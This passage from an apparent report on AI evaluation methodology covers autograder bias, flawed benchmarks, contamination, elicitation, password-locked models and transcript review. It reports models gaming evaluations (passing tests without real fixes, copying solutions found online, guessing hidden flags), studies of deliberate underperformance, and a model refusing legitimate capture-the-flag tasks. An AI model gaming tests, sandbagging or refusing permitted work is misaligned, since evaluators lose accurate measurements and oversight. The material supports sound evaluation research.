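Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the autograder's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects):

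true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) ≈ 0.07.

This autograder overstates true rates below one third and understates those above it. A model with a true rate of 83% would be expected to score 68%. Even a perfect model would be expected to score only 80%, so a rule-out threshold of 90% would be almost meaningless.

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by comparing the autograder's grades with people's, and a small comparison adds a lot of uncertainty. If they use 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to practice questions, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval for the corrected rate of 0% to about 15%. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how often the autograder passes wrong answers, so grading more test answers automatically would barely narrow the interval. When correct answers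 are this rare, having experts grade a random sample of the test answers can be better. If they found 20 correct answers among 280, the interval would be about 5% to 11%.

The correction works only if the autograder makes errors at the same rates on the test answers as on the practice answers. Lee and colleagues show that, if it does, the correction still works when the two sets contain different shares of correct answers. But an autograder may judge one model's answers more accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026) found this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* when two autograders marked biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

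Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than the other model's, but the raw autograder grades put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points with one autograder and 22 with the other. The intervals for all these estimates excluded zero. Both autograders were much less accurate on Gemma's answers and especially bad at rejecting its wrong ones. A different correction, using a separate human-graded sample for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

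In mathematics, the models were nearly equal and the autograders seemed about as accurate on both, yet the shared correction produced a false difference. Two subjects are too few to show how common such failures are, but they show that a corrected score can be worse than a raw one. Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken their claims when an autograder is poor or treats models differently.

Evaluators who validate an autograder against human graders should disclose how many answers the human graders marked, how those answers were chosen, which model wrote them, and how the graders settled disagreements. A single agreement figure is not enough, because if only 7% of answers are correct, an autograder that rejects every answer will agree with the human graders 93% of the time. Evaluators should report agreement separately for correct and incorrect answers, and state whether the autograder's errors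 raise or lower the final score.

In the example, the evaluators could write: "Two biologists graded 200 practice answers from this model. The autograder passed 80 of the 100 answers they marked correct and 10 of the 100 they marked wrong, so we corrected the score from 15% to 7% (95% interval 0% to 15%)."

### Faulty items and contamination

Comparing an autograder with experts doesn't help if the test item is faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, with three experts reviewing each one.

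OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second check. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified the faults they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems were flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a specific function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

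The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, even though three experts had approved each of them. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the full set, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model kept failing. This selection probably also missed tests that were too lenient, since models pass those. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because blaming the tests made its own model's failures look better.

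Flawed tests of this sort lower scores, but contamination (the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data) can raise them. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the problem description omitted a parameter that the tests required, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it.

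OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns to try different prompts and get the model to recall details. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems. This is good evidence that they had seen those problems in training, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. A score of 80% could therefore be too low because of faulty tests, too high because of contamination, or about right because the two errors cancelled out.

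OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the counts exclude any faults it missed.

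The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, these models must have passed some of the broken ones. They could do so because some tests accepted incomplete fixes. Models could also gain points by copying solutions from the projects' version histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models did this.

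Keeping test items private reduces contamination, but it also means fewer people can notice mistakes. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is almost entirely private. The research organization Epoch AI developed it with funding from OpenAI and reviewed it with the help of AI in 2026. In a notice dated 11 May in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow.

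Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a new version of the benchmark, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Unlike the 59.4% from SWE-bench Verified, this percentage applies to the whole set. The original problems contained these errors even though mathematicians had vetted them. Epoch AI also discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, which readers need to know when they compare OpenAI's scores with those of its competitors.

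Faulty items can distort other measurements too. The Princeton researchers studied whether AI agents could predict their own success on τ-bench, a customer-service test. Some answer keys were wrong, so an agent that was confident and correct could look overconfident. When the researchers used only verified tasks, nearly every agent scored better on self-prediction.

An outside body can hold the test items to keep them from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't access. Such a programme still needs people to check the items. An evaluator who has checked the items and kept them from the developer could write: "Three specialists who had not written the items checked all 100 before the test and replaced six faulty ones. Nobody has published the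 items or given them to the developer."

### Choices in the analysis

Even with sound items and correct grades, the result can depend on how analysts turn the grades into a headline number. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR runs each model on about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results:

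chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2026, METR (2026) explained that this calculation had mistakenly included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made the curves too shallow. The strongest models succeeded at most of the tasks, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated their time horizons. Removing it cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, although the models' answers and grades had not changed.

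Other choices can have larger effects. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest on METR's list, was about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's results had improved. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to about 7 hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

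The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A rough adjustment for this error lowered the Claude Opus 4.6 horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR warns against putting much weight on the exact figure.

METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and most of the alternative results fall inside them. However, the intervals reflect variation in the tasks and the model's attempts, and do not account for errors in the human times or the choice of curve. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

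Readers can examine these problems because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the code and data, records the March correction, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR could summarize the main sensitivity in one sentence: "The 50% time horizon is about 12 hours on all tasks and about 7 hours without the public ones, and the confidence interval does not account for errors in the human times or the choice of curve."

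## Experiments on how elicitation and prompting change results

Elicitation changes the answers a model gives, whereas METR's time horizons moved because analysts recalculated them from existing answers. The same model can score very differently on the same items depending on how evaluators prompt and equip it, so a low score from a poor set-up gives little support to an argument that the model lacks a capability. Researchers have measured many of these effects in controlled experiments.

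### What evaluators can vary

| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Wording and format | Unclear instructions can lead the model to answer a different question, or to give a correct answer in a form that the grader rejects. |
| Worked examples | Solved items in the prompt show the model what kind of answer the evaluators want. |
| Sampling settings | A higher "temperature" makes the model choose less likely words more often, so its answers vary more. |
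| Reasoning effort | A model that writes more reasoning before it answers has more chances to work through a problem and catch its mistakes. |
| Token budget | A token is a word or part of a word. A model that reaches its limit before it finishes usually fails the item. |
| Attempts | Extra attempts raise the score if one success is enough. |
| Tools | A calculator, search engine or code interpreter can make up for skills that the model lacks. |
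| Scaffold | Good software helps the model plan, keep notes and recover from errors. Bad software wastes tokens or loses information. |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training changes the model itself. It can bring out an ability or teach a new one. |
| Safeguards | Active safeguards can lower the score by making a capable model refuse, or by blocking its answers. |

The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

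1 − (1 − 0.10)<sup>*k*</sup>,

or about 65% for ten attempts. Evaluators call this measure pass@*k*. The 65% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can check each answer and keep trying, while the 10% applies to one who has to rely on the first answer.

Evaluators also need to decide whether to test with safeguards on or off, depending on what the score is for. A score with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, while a score with them off is closer to what the model can do. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to state which they chose and why, and to record any attempts to get around the safeguards. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed the document in July 2026.

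Evaluators can't freely choose everything in the table, because they often use a model through a company that runs it for them. Two providers of the same model may allow different lengths of input, or one may compress the model to save money. The network suggests running a few practice items first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean the evaluators are using a degraded version of the model.

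### Prompt format and settings

Early evidence showed that formatting alone can change results substantially. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only features such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Answer", keeping the worked examples and the meaning of the instructions the same. On each of 53 tasks, they measured the gap between the best and worst of ten random formats. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions didn't eliminate this sensitivity.

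Formatting also changed which model scored higher. Sclar and colleagues took cases in which one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points, then switched to another format. About 14% of the time, the other model then led by at least two points. In roughly three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items. Even correct error bars would therefore not have revealed the problem, because they are calculated for a fixed prompt.

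Much of this sensitivity may come from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Where possible, it graded the answers both by a rigid automatic method and with an AI judge that looked for the right meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the rigid method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Using the AI judge also raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

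For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Sclar and colleagues used the same kind of measure for their main results, so the finding bears directly on their earlier study. A model might well have written the correct answer if they had let it answer freely. On mathematics problems, however, where software could recognize equivalent expressions, Hua and colleagues found that both grading methods gave similarly stable results.

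Individual answers can change even when the average score stays stable. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this was true of only 52%. Gains and losses mostly cancel out in the average, but an attacker who wants one particular problem solved can reword the request until it works.

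Newer and larger models seem to be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found less sensitivity in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Adding a single worked example also reduced sensitivity substantially.

 

Other settings also change the scores of reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small reasoning models on mathematics. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Running one model on five different computer clusters moved its score by up to 8 points on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 questions. Leaving out the chat template, the message format a model was trained on, lowered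 scores.

Chance accounts for part of the difference in scores between temperatures. The researchers tried eleven temperatures and averaged ten runs at each. If a single run typically differs from the model's average by 5 points, the highest and lowest of those eleven averages would be about 5 points apart even if temperature had no effect.

In a small test on a more recent model, GPT-5.2, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found little change when the prompt was paraphrased. An AI judge found at least one error in the model's reasoning in 23% of cases under the original prompt and 26% under the paraphrase. With 50 scenarios per prompt, the difference could easily be chance. The paper separately tested the judge's prompt, which can affect the measurement but, unlike the model's prompt, not the model's reasoning.

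For a recent model with a tolerant grader, rewording the prompt may change the average score by only a point or two. In Hua and colleagues' tests on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across prompt templates was 2 points or less for all seven models. Evaluators can check the effect of rewording with little computation by running several templates on part of the test. Sclar and colleagues recommend publishing the range of scores instead of a single score.

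### Reasoning, token budgets and scaffolds

Giving a model additional resources, such as tools, can affect results more than rewording its prompt. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers and users can apply to an already trained model, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. It compared them by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. A technique that helps as much as a fivefold increase in training compute has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

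Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. In one case, a model produced 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem and a second model picked the best. The gain was more than 26, but each answer cost about 200 times as much to produce. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The models are also old, and developers have since trained many models to reason step by step without a special prompt.

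*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled comparison by running one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, with ten reasoning strategies on six tasks, 30 times each. The model's average score was 13% when asked for the answer directly and 28% when asked to reason step by step. The best strategy, an evolutionary search over partial solutions, scored 45%. One form of tree search scored only 9%, although it cost far more than asking directly. An elaborate scaffold therefore doesn't guarantee good elicitation, and an evaluator who had tried only that tree search would have greatly underestimated the model.

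More reasoning doesn't always help. Potatmitis and colleagues ran three newer models at several levels of reasoning effort, ten times each. The models used more tokens at each higher level, but the differences in score were too small to distinguish from variation between runs. The International Network's guidance says that higher effort generally improves performance, especially in advanced mathematics, but it also notes that the benefit depends on the subject, so both may be right. Evaluators would have to test several levels on their own tasks to find out whether higher effort helps.

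Token limits matter most for long tasks. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that low limits cut models off before they finished and reduced their scores. In the published results they surveyed, most developers had allowed about 32,000 tokens per answer, but a few had allowed only about 3,000. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has found higher success rates on cyber tasks with larger token budgets. If success is still rising at the largest budget the evaluators tried, a failure shows only that the model couldn't finish the task within that budget, and an attacker who used more tokens might succeed.

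The choice of scaffold could matter a lot to a safety decision. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60% on a set of interactive tasks with a standard scaffold used for every model, but 95% with one that better manages what the model keeps in its working text.

The 60% score is better for comparing models, but it underestimates what this model can do by at least 35 points. If the test measures a dangerous skill and a score below 70% rules that skill out, the developer could declare it absent based on the first scaffold. Repeating the run with that scaffold would not let anyone infer the second score.

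### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

In all these experiments, the highest score shows only the best that anyone has managed so far. To find out how much an elicitation method misses, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned capable models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model. They could see a model's true level by using the password, and then tried to recover that level without it.

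Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked best. For code and mathematics, where answers are long, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. On a fourth task, where models had to explain mistakes in code, some performance stayed hidden, probably because the models couldn't imitate the demonstrations well.

Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama-7B, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their true level, no matter how many examples they were given. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, and Greenblatt and colleagues think this result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from that test. This problem will grow if models become more capable than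 the people who write the demonstrations.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it produces itself. This recovered most of the hidden ability in code and in explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution, so there was little to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues used locked models for the same purpose in 2025. Later that year, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues gave the problem to a team that didn't know which models had hidden abilities. Prompting was unreliable. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every locked model, but training on demonstrations of other tasks didn't. Evaluators who fine-tune on a harmless substitute to avoid dangerous material may therefore miss hidden abilities.

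A single demonstration sometimes also raised the scores of models with no hidden capabilities. A score may rise after fine-tuning because the model hadn't understood the task or because training taught it something, so a rise doesn't prove that the model had deliberately underperformed. For a safety case, the explanation can matter less than the size of the rise, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model would get the same benefit.

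Both studies suggest a way to validate elicitation when a model's true ability is unknown. A developer could hide an ability in copies of its own model and ask the evaluators to find it, much as a laboratory checks a disease test on samples it knows to be positive. This would give an estimate of *m*, the share of capable models that score low, which no one had a way to measure in the earlier example. If the evaluators miss the ability in three of ten copies, the estimate of *m* is 30%, and the chance in that example that a model with a low score is capable is about 12%. Ten copies give only a rough estimate, however. The 95% interval for *m* runs from about 11% to 60%, which puts the chance between about 5% and 21%.

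This estimate would probably be too optimistic. Taylor and colleagues warn that locked abilities may be easier to recover than ones a model hides for its own reasons, and they tested only ten models on tasks with clear right answers. A small-scale experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked later. The method also doesn't measure what better tools or scaffolds would add. Failure to recover a locked ability is strong evidence that the elicitation is inadequate, but success is weaker evidence that it is good enough.

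### Overfitting the prompt to the test

Elicitation can also make a score too high. Suppose evaluators write ten prompts that are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and try them all on the same 50 items. Luck will put some above 50% and others below. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7.1 points. If the errors are independent, the expected score of the best prompt is

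0.50 + 1.54 × 0.071 ≈ 0.61,

where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The evaluators would report about 61%, but on new items the winning prompt would be expected to score 50% again.

The bias grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of items. With 100 prompts, the best prompt would score about 68%. With ten prompts and 200 items, it would score about 55%. The prompts' errors are rarely independent, because an easy set of items raises every prompt's score. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten prompts on 50 items would score about 58%.

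An inflated score is less worrying than a deflated one when a developer argues that a model lacks a capability, but it can badly distort a comparison between models. A developer that tries ten prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's could gain several points from luck alone.

The International Network calls tuning on the same data that produce the final result one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to divide the items into sets with no overlap:

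- An exploratory set of two to five items, which evaluators use to try things out by hand and see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, on which they compare prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, which they leave alone until they have finished tuning and then use for the published score.

For the 50-item test, this could mean 3 items for exploration, 35 for tuning and 12 for evaluation. The final score would no longer benefit from the choice of prompt, but it would be very imprecise. If the model solved 6 of the 12 items, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 25% to 75%. The network presents its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. With 1,000 items, evaluators could tune on 200 and keep nearly 800 for the final score.

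Items in the tuning and evaluation sets can be too similar even if none appears in both. If five questions concern the same failed experiment and four are in the tuning set, the fifth is a poor check on whether the prompt works elsewhere, so related questions should stay in the same set. Evaluators also lose the benefit of the split if they see a disappointing final score, go back to tuning, and use the evaluation set again.

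The network therefore asks evaluators to log every setting they tried, including the ones they discarded, with the reason for each change and its effect on the results. Readers can use the log to judge both kinds of error. If it lists only two prompts, the evaluators may have missed a better one, and if it lists 200 with no separate evaluation set, luck probably contributed to the score.

### Standard settings or the best for each model

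Evaluators can compare results directly if they give every model the same prompt, tools and budget, but they get a better estimate of how much a model can do if they tune the set-up for it. Suppose tuning raises model A's score from 62% with the standard set-up to 66%, and model B's from 55% to 78%. A customer who plans to use the standard set-up should prefer A, but a regulator worried about misuse should be more concerned about B.

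Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so any fixed format gives some models an advantage. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and similar settings for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. With this approach, they could not reproduce gains of 10 to 15 points that the OpenRS developers had reported over their starting model. If settings are tuned better for a new model than for an old one, a comparison can show progress where there was little or none.

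The International Network treats eliciting answers and grading them separately. Grading should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should also be the same when evaluators are testing how models respond to a particular set-up, but they can differ when evaluators are testing what each model can do. Differences are easier to defend if evaluators put similar effort into every model and disclose how much.

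For dangerous capabilities, publishing both the standard and the tuned score seems best. Readers can use the standard score to compare the model with other models and earlier versions, and the tuned score to check it against a rule-out threshold. Tuning is expensive, so evaluators with little money may have to choose between them. If they want to show that a capability is absent, they should prioritize the tuned score.

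The network's document deals mainly with questions a computer can grade and leaves out much of what is specific to agents, such as scaffold design. That is a significant gap, given how much scaffolds changed the scores above. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

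### What could show that elicitation was sufficient

No test can prove that a better prompt doesn't exist. Greenblatt and colleagues define a capability as something a model shows under at least one reasonable prompt, and they accept that this makes its absence hard to demonstrate. They count a prompt as reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French dictionary isn't. A safety case has to cover a wider range of prompts, because an attacker can supply a dictionary.

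Evaluators can still collect evidence by checking whether scores level off as they increase the token budget or do more rounds of tuning. A plateau is reassuring, but only about the methods they tried. In the invented test with two scaffolds, for example, the model might have stayed near 60% on the first scaffold through many changes of wording.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations is a stronger check, since it recovered most hidden abilities when prompting was unreliable. If a model's score barely changes after such training, the low score is less likely to be due to a poor prompt. The demonstrations have to be correct and cover the same kind of task, and producing them may be unsafe or impossible for some dangerous tasks. Evaluators can then use locked copies of the model to test whether the whole procedure finds abilities known to be there.

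A second team that hasn't seen the first team's prompts could look for a better set-up. If it spends a similar amount of time and money and gains only a point or two, confidence in the first score should rise. If it gains 20 points, the first score was not an upper bound, and the second probably isn't one either.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker assumed in the safety case and on how far the model's score is below the threshold. If a model scores 10% after fine-tuning and the threshold is 70%, the elicitation could be quite imperfect without changing the conclusion. If it scores 65%, even a modest improvement would matter, and an evaluator who tried only a few prompts has no good basis for ruling out the capability.

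## What reading the transcripts of test runs reveals

Evaluators have to read the transcripts, the full records of a model's inputs, outputs and actions in each run, to find out whether the model attempted every task, because it may not have done so even with good prompts and tools. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviews 6,390 transcripts from nine anonymous models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. One model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. About 95% of its messages in those transcripts were a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". These attempts counted as failures in the pass rate, but UK AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether the model was able to solve tasks it hadn't tried.

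Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 35 of the other 70. Its score is 35%, and its success rate on the tasks it attempted is 50%. Without the refusals, it could have scored anywhere between 35% and 65%. A safety case that relies on a rule-out threshold of 50% would need evidence of where in that range the score would fall.

### Faults that lower a score and faults that raise it

| What happened | Usual effect on the score | What a reviewer might see |
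|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Lower | The model declines, or stops using its tools and asks the user for help. |
| Formatting failure | Lower | The answer is correct, but the grader doesn't recognize its form. |
| Broken or missing tool | Lower | The same error message appears again and again. |
| Degraded copy of the model | Lower | The output is garbled or cut short, or looks normal but contains more mistakes. |
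| Answer found online or in leftover files | Higher | The model opens a page or file that contains the solution. |
| Test passed without solving the task | Higher | The submission satisfies the grader but wouldn't work anywhere else. |

Faults in test runs can lower scores substantially. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several evaluators. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Researchers improved performance on one cyber test by 10% by installing missing software packages. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on a set of software tasks.

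A degraded copy of a model is harder to recognize. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several causes of degradation besides compression, including bugs in the software that runs the model and an incorrect message format. The risk is greatest when evaluators run the model on their own computers. Comparing a few results with the developer's published scores reveals only large faults. If the published score is 80% and the evaluators run 50 items, sampling error can move their result by 11 points in either direction, so a copy that had lost 8 points could easily pass the check. For a private test of a dangerous capability, there may be no published score. Evaluators would then have to make the comparison on a public test and assume that any fault affects both tests equally.

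### How evaluators review transcripts

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure on behalf of UK AISI, its US counterpart and several other groups in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Evaluators begin by deciding what they want to find out, because this determines which mistakes matter. As Kirgis and colleagues explain, someone looking for rare dangerous actions should worry most about missing one, since people can check the few cases that turn up. Someone who wants to know how a behaviour affects the score has to limit false alarms as well. The logs must also be complete. A reviewer who can't see the task instructions, for example, can't tell whether the model broke them.

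People then read a sample of the transcripts. A random sample shows roughly how common a problem is, while a targeted one is better for finding problems. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit a token limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Reading alone can miss rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 1% of its runs, a random sample of 50 transcripts has about a 60% chance of containing no cheating. Even if all 50 are clean, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate is almost 6%.

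Evaluators build scanners, which are programs or language models that search every transcript for a particular behaviour. In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. They read transcripts and found that models were declining some steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals phrased in other ways, so they had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

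A scanner needs clear definitions, with examples of what does and doesn't count. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that its scanners became more reliable when it gave them the intended solution to each task. It started with scanners that flagged too much, then had people review the flags and tighten the rules. It also combined the outputs of several models, which reduced the effect of any one model's occasional mistakes.

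The next step is to validate the scanner against human labels by measuring its precision (the share of flagged transcripts that really contain the behaviour) and its recall (the share of real cases that it flags). Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating. A scanner that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 will flag 67 transcripts. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 27%, so people would need to check every flag before changing a score. They would also need to read some unflagged transcripts to look for missed cases, though a random sample of 100 from the 933 unflagged transcripts would probably contain neither of the two misses.

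The refusal scanner in the worked example was 99.0% accurate on 400 samples, but a single researcher supplied the labels. The team also changed a definition after reviewing the scanner's errors, then tested the new version on the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues advise validating a scanner on transcripts that weren't used to develop it, for the same reason that evaluators shouldn't tune a prompt on the items that produce the final score. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and credits the result to Sonnet 4 in the next. The inconsistency matters little in a demonstration, but in an evaluation report it would leave readers unsure which scanner the evaluators had validated.

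Once evaluators have found a fault, they can repair it and rerun the affected items. If a tool was broken in 20 tasks, they should rerun all 20, including any that the model passed. Rerunning only the failures gives the model a second chance, which would raise the expected score of a model that succeeds half the time from 50% to 75%. Fixing refusals may require a different prompt or a version of the model without safeguards. The report can then give the scores before and after the repair, with the number of items that changed.

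### What the reviews have found

Kirgis and colleagues applied their method to the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Across 13 AI agents, the average share of tasks solved on all five attempts was 20.8% for the full set and 40.0% for the tasks without faults.

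These averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so removing those tasks, which were half the test, almost had to double the result. The corrected score may be too high, because the instructions for the automated scanners covered only failed runs. A task that let agents pass without doing the work could have stayed in the test.

The τ-bench study also shows how far reviewers can disagree about which tasks are faulty. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers had listed as faulty, plus 12 that they considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25, plus 9 others. A separate team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks and agreed with the researchers on 20 of them, so human labels are an imperfect standard.

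In 2025, CAISI scanned its existing logs for cheating, which raises scores. On SWE-bench Verified, it found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but didn't properly fix the bug, and that o3 had passed two by consulting a newer version of the code. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved three tasks and o3 solved one using solutions they found online. People confirmed each case, but the scan may have missed others.

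The SWE-bench cases would change a model's score by about one point at most. But CAISI's version of CVE-Bench has only 15 tasks, so a single task is worth almost seven points, and several models passed tasks there without exploiting the intended software vulnerability. The effect can also be large on tests whose answers are online. CAISI cites an experiment in which the testing company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, and performance fell by about 15%.

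Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried to guess the hidden string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. These failed guesses show how a model responds when it is stuck, though they don't inflate its score.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it examined tried to cheat on some cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, UK AISI examined five models, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its scanner can miss cases. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. This review is useful, but it can't rule out cheating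 that the reviewers failed to recognize.

Cheating rates from different evaluators aren't directly comparable. CAISI counts any solution that goes against the evaluator's intent, even if the instructions didn't forbid it. UK AISI counts actions that are outside the task's scope or explicitly prohibited, and its rates include failed attempts. A report that gives a cheating rate therefore needs to define cheating and state whether the rate includes failed attempts.

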